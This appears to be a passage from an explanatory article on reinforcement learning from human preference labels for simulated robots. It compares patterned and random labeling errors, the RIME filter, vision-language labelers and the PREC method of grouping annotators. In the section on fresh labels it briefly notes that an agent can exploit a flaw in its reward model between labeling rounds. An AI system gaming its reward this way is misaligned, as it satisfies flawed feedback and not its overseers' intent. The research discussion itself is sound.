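| Different torques and an unsure model | 338 | 403 | 130 |

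Every kind of patterned error in the table did more damage than random errors on the Quadruped, but most did less on the Walker. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often above 100.

Li and colleagues tested eight kinds of patterned error on the three robots and compared each with random errors, which gives 24 comparisons at each error rate. The patterned errors led to lower returns than random errors in 20 of the 24 comparisons at a rate of 10%, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. These counts don't measure the size of the differences. All eight comparisons for a robot also share one baseline of five runs, so if those runs happened to score high, every pattern would look harmful.

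Labeling errors between similar clips can be fairly harmless. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that process images and text, to judge a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model mislabeled 46% of pairs, yet the agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs in which the poles leaned at nearly the same angle.

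The medium-sized model showed the opposite result. It was wrong 7% of the time, and its agent scored −158, compared with −22 for an agent trained on randomly flipped labels. The researchers ran the larger models only once, so this difference may be due to chance. In a harder task, where a robot arm had to push a football into a goal, the models were wrong on 30% to 46% of pairs and no agent learned the task. In one case, a model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal.

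### Does filtering help?

Li and colleagues conclude that filters designed for random errors have difficulty with patterned ones, and that methods without a filter did better than RIME in most settings. But they compared RIME with three such methods, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, and RIME counted as worse in a setting if any one of them scored higher.

RIME, however, had a higher average return than PEBBLE in 54 of 84 cases with patterned errors, which covered three walking tasks, seven kinds of error and four error rates. The filter's advantage was about as common with random errors, where RIME was ahead in 8 of 12 cases. It depended more on the robot, since with patterned errors RIME was ahead in 24 of 28 cases on the Quadruped but only 10 of 28 on the Cheetah.

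Knowing the pattern of errors helps much more. In one test on the Walker, errors were concentrated among pairs of similar clips, and the system was given both this pattern and the share of wrong labels. It dropped that share of pairs, starting with the most similar, and consistently beat ordinary RIME. When the system was given the pattern but not the error rate, training on only the least similar half of the pairs helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. At lower rates, discarding half of the labels loses more good information.

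A project team could apply this idea if it knew, for example, that annotators struggle when the robot's feet are hidden. It would have to learn this from repeated questions or interviews, because a wrong label with low loss looks the same as a correct one.

A shared misreading can therefore make a filter harmful. Suppose most annotators put height before distance when they judge Hoppers, although the instructions put distance first. The reward model learns to favour height, so the mistaken labels have low loss. The few annotators who read the instructions correctly produce the labels with the highest loss, and the filter may discard or reverse their answers.

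Li and colleagues tested something similar by reversing the labels for which the wrong answer was closest to the reward model's prediction. RIME's average return was lower with these errors than with random ones in every setting on three robot-arm tasks and on the Cheetah, but higher at every error rate on the Walker. A real misreading would be more consistent, because annotators would apply the same mistaken rule whatever the reward model predicted.

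SARA, the method based on sets of winning clips, has the same weakness.

### Separating annotators

If annotators disagree in a consistent way, a project can keep their labels apart instead of averaging them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort people into a few groups and fit one reward model to each. Their method, PREC, uses "good" or "bad" labels for single clips instead of comparisons. It works as follows:

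1. A network learns to predict how each action changes the robot's situation. This stage uses everybody's recordings but no labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it.
2. For each person, the system calculates how well each group's reward model explains that person's labels and assigns the person to the best match.
3. It refits each group's reward model, giving full weight to labels from its members and a small weight to labels from everyone else. The small weight keeps a group with few members from memorising their mistakes.
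4. It repeats the assignment and refitting, then trains one policy for each group.

The assignment is fairly sensitive because it pools evidence over many labels. Suppose one reward model gives each of a person's labels a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.6. After 50 labels, the person's answers are about 2,200 times more likely under the first model than under the second.

The researchers tested PREC on 30 simulated people who cared to different degrees about three qualities, such as steady posture and saving energy. Each person gave 50 labels, or 100 on some robots. Dividing the people into two, three or five groups, with one policy per group, generally satisfied them better than one shared policy or a separate policy for each person. This mostly remained true when added errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

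The advantage over a separate policy for each person makes sense, because 50 labels are too few to fit a reward model reliably. In another test, with five groups, PREC's grouping scored 0.54 (out of a maximum of 1) on a measure of how clearly the groups differed. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the qualities people cared about.

However, the added errors affected each label independently, and no simulated person misread a task. The researchers leave tests with real people and robots to future work.

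If half of the annotators misread an instruction, a method like PREC could put them in one group and the careful readers in another. Whoever wrote the instructions could then watch each group's policy and see the difference. The method cannot determine which group is right, because a difference in taste could produce the same split. If all the annotators misread the instruction in the same way, the method cannot detect the error because their labels don't disagree.

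### Fresh labels and shared misreadings

Fresh labels correct many of the reward model's own errors, as the frozen-model tests show, but the corrections take time. In Ibarz and colleagues' human experiments, people labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between rounds. The agent could spend much of that time exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

New labels cannot correct an error that annotators keep repeating, as they did with OpenAI's grasping robot. When annotators share a misreading, collecting labels throughout training may even be worse than collecting them only early, because the agent keeps getting feedback on how to satisfy the mistaken rule.

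None of these three remedies can detect a misreading of the instructions that all annotators share. Filters and grouping depend on disagreement between labels, and fresh labels repeat the misreading on new clips. Detecting it requires a standard from outside the group, such as answers from the person who wrote the instructions.

Test pairs are better at revealing a misread rule when the correct reading and the misreading give different answers on them. Suppose again that annotators who misread the rule put height before distance, that the two readings give different answers on 10% of ordinary pairs, and that all annotators slip on 10% of their answers. If the author checks 20 ordinary pairs, annotators who read the rule correctly will disagree with the author on about 2 of them, and those who misread it will disagree on 3 or 4, a difference the author could easily miss. If the author instead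 picks 20 pairs in which one robot clearly travels further and the other is higher, the expected numbers of disagreements are 2 and 18.

This works only for misreadings the author has thought of. To find others, the author has to watch the trained agent, preferably from camera angles the annotators did not have.
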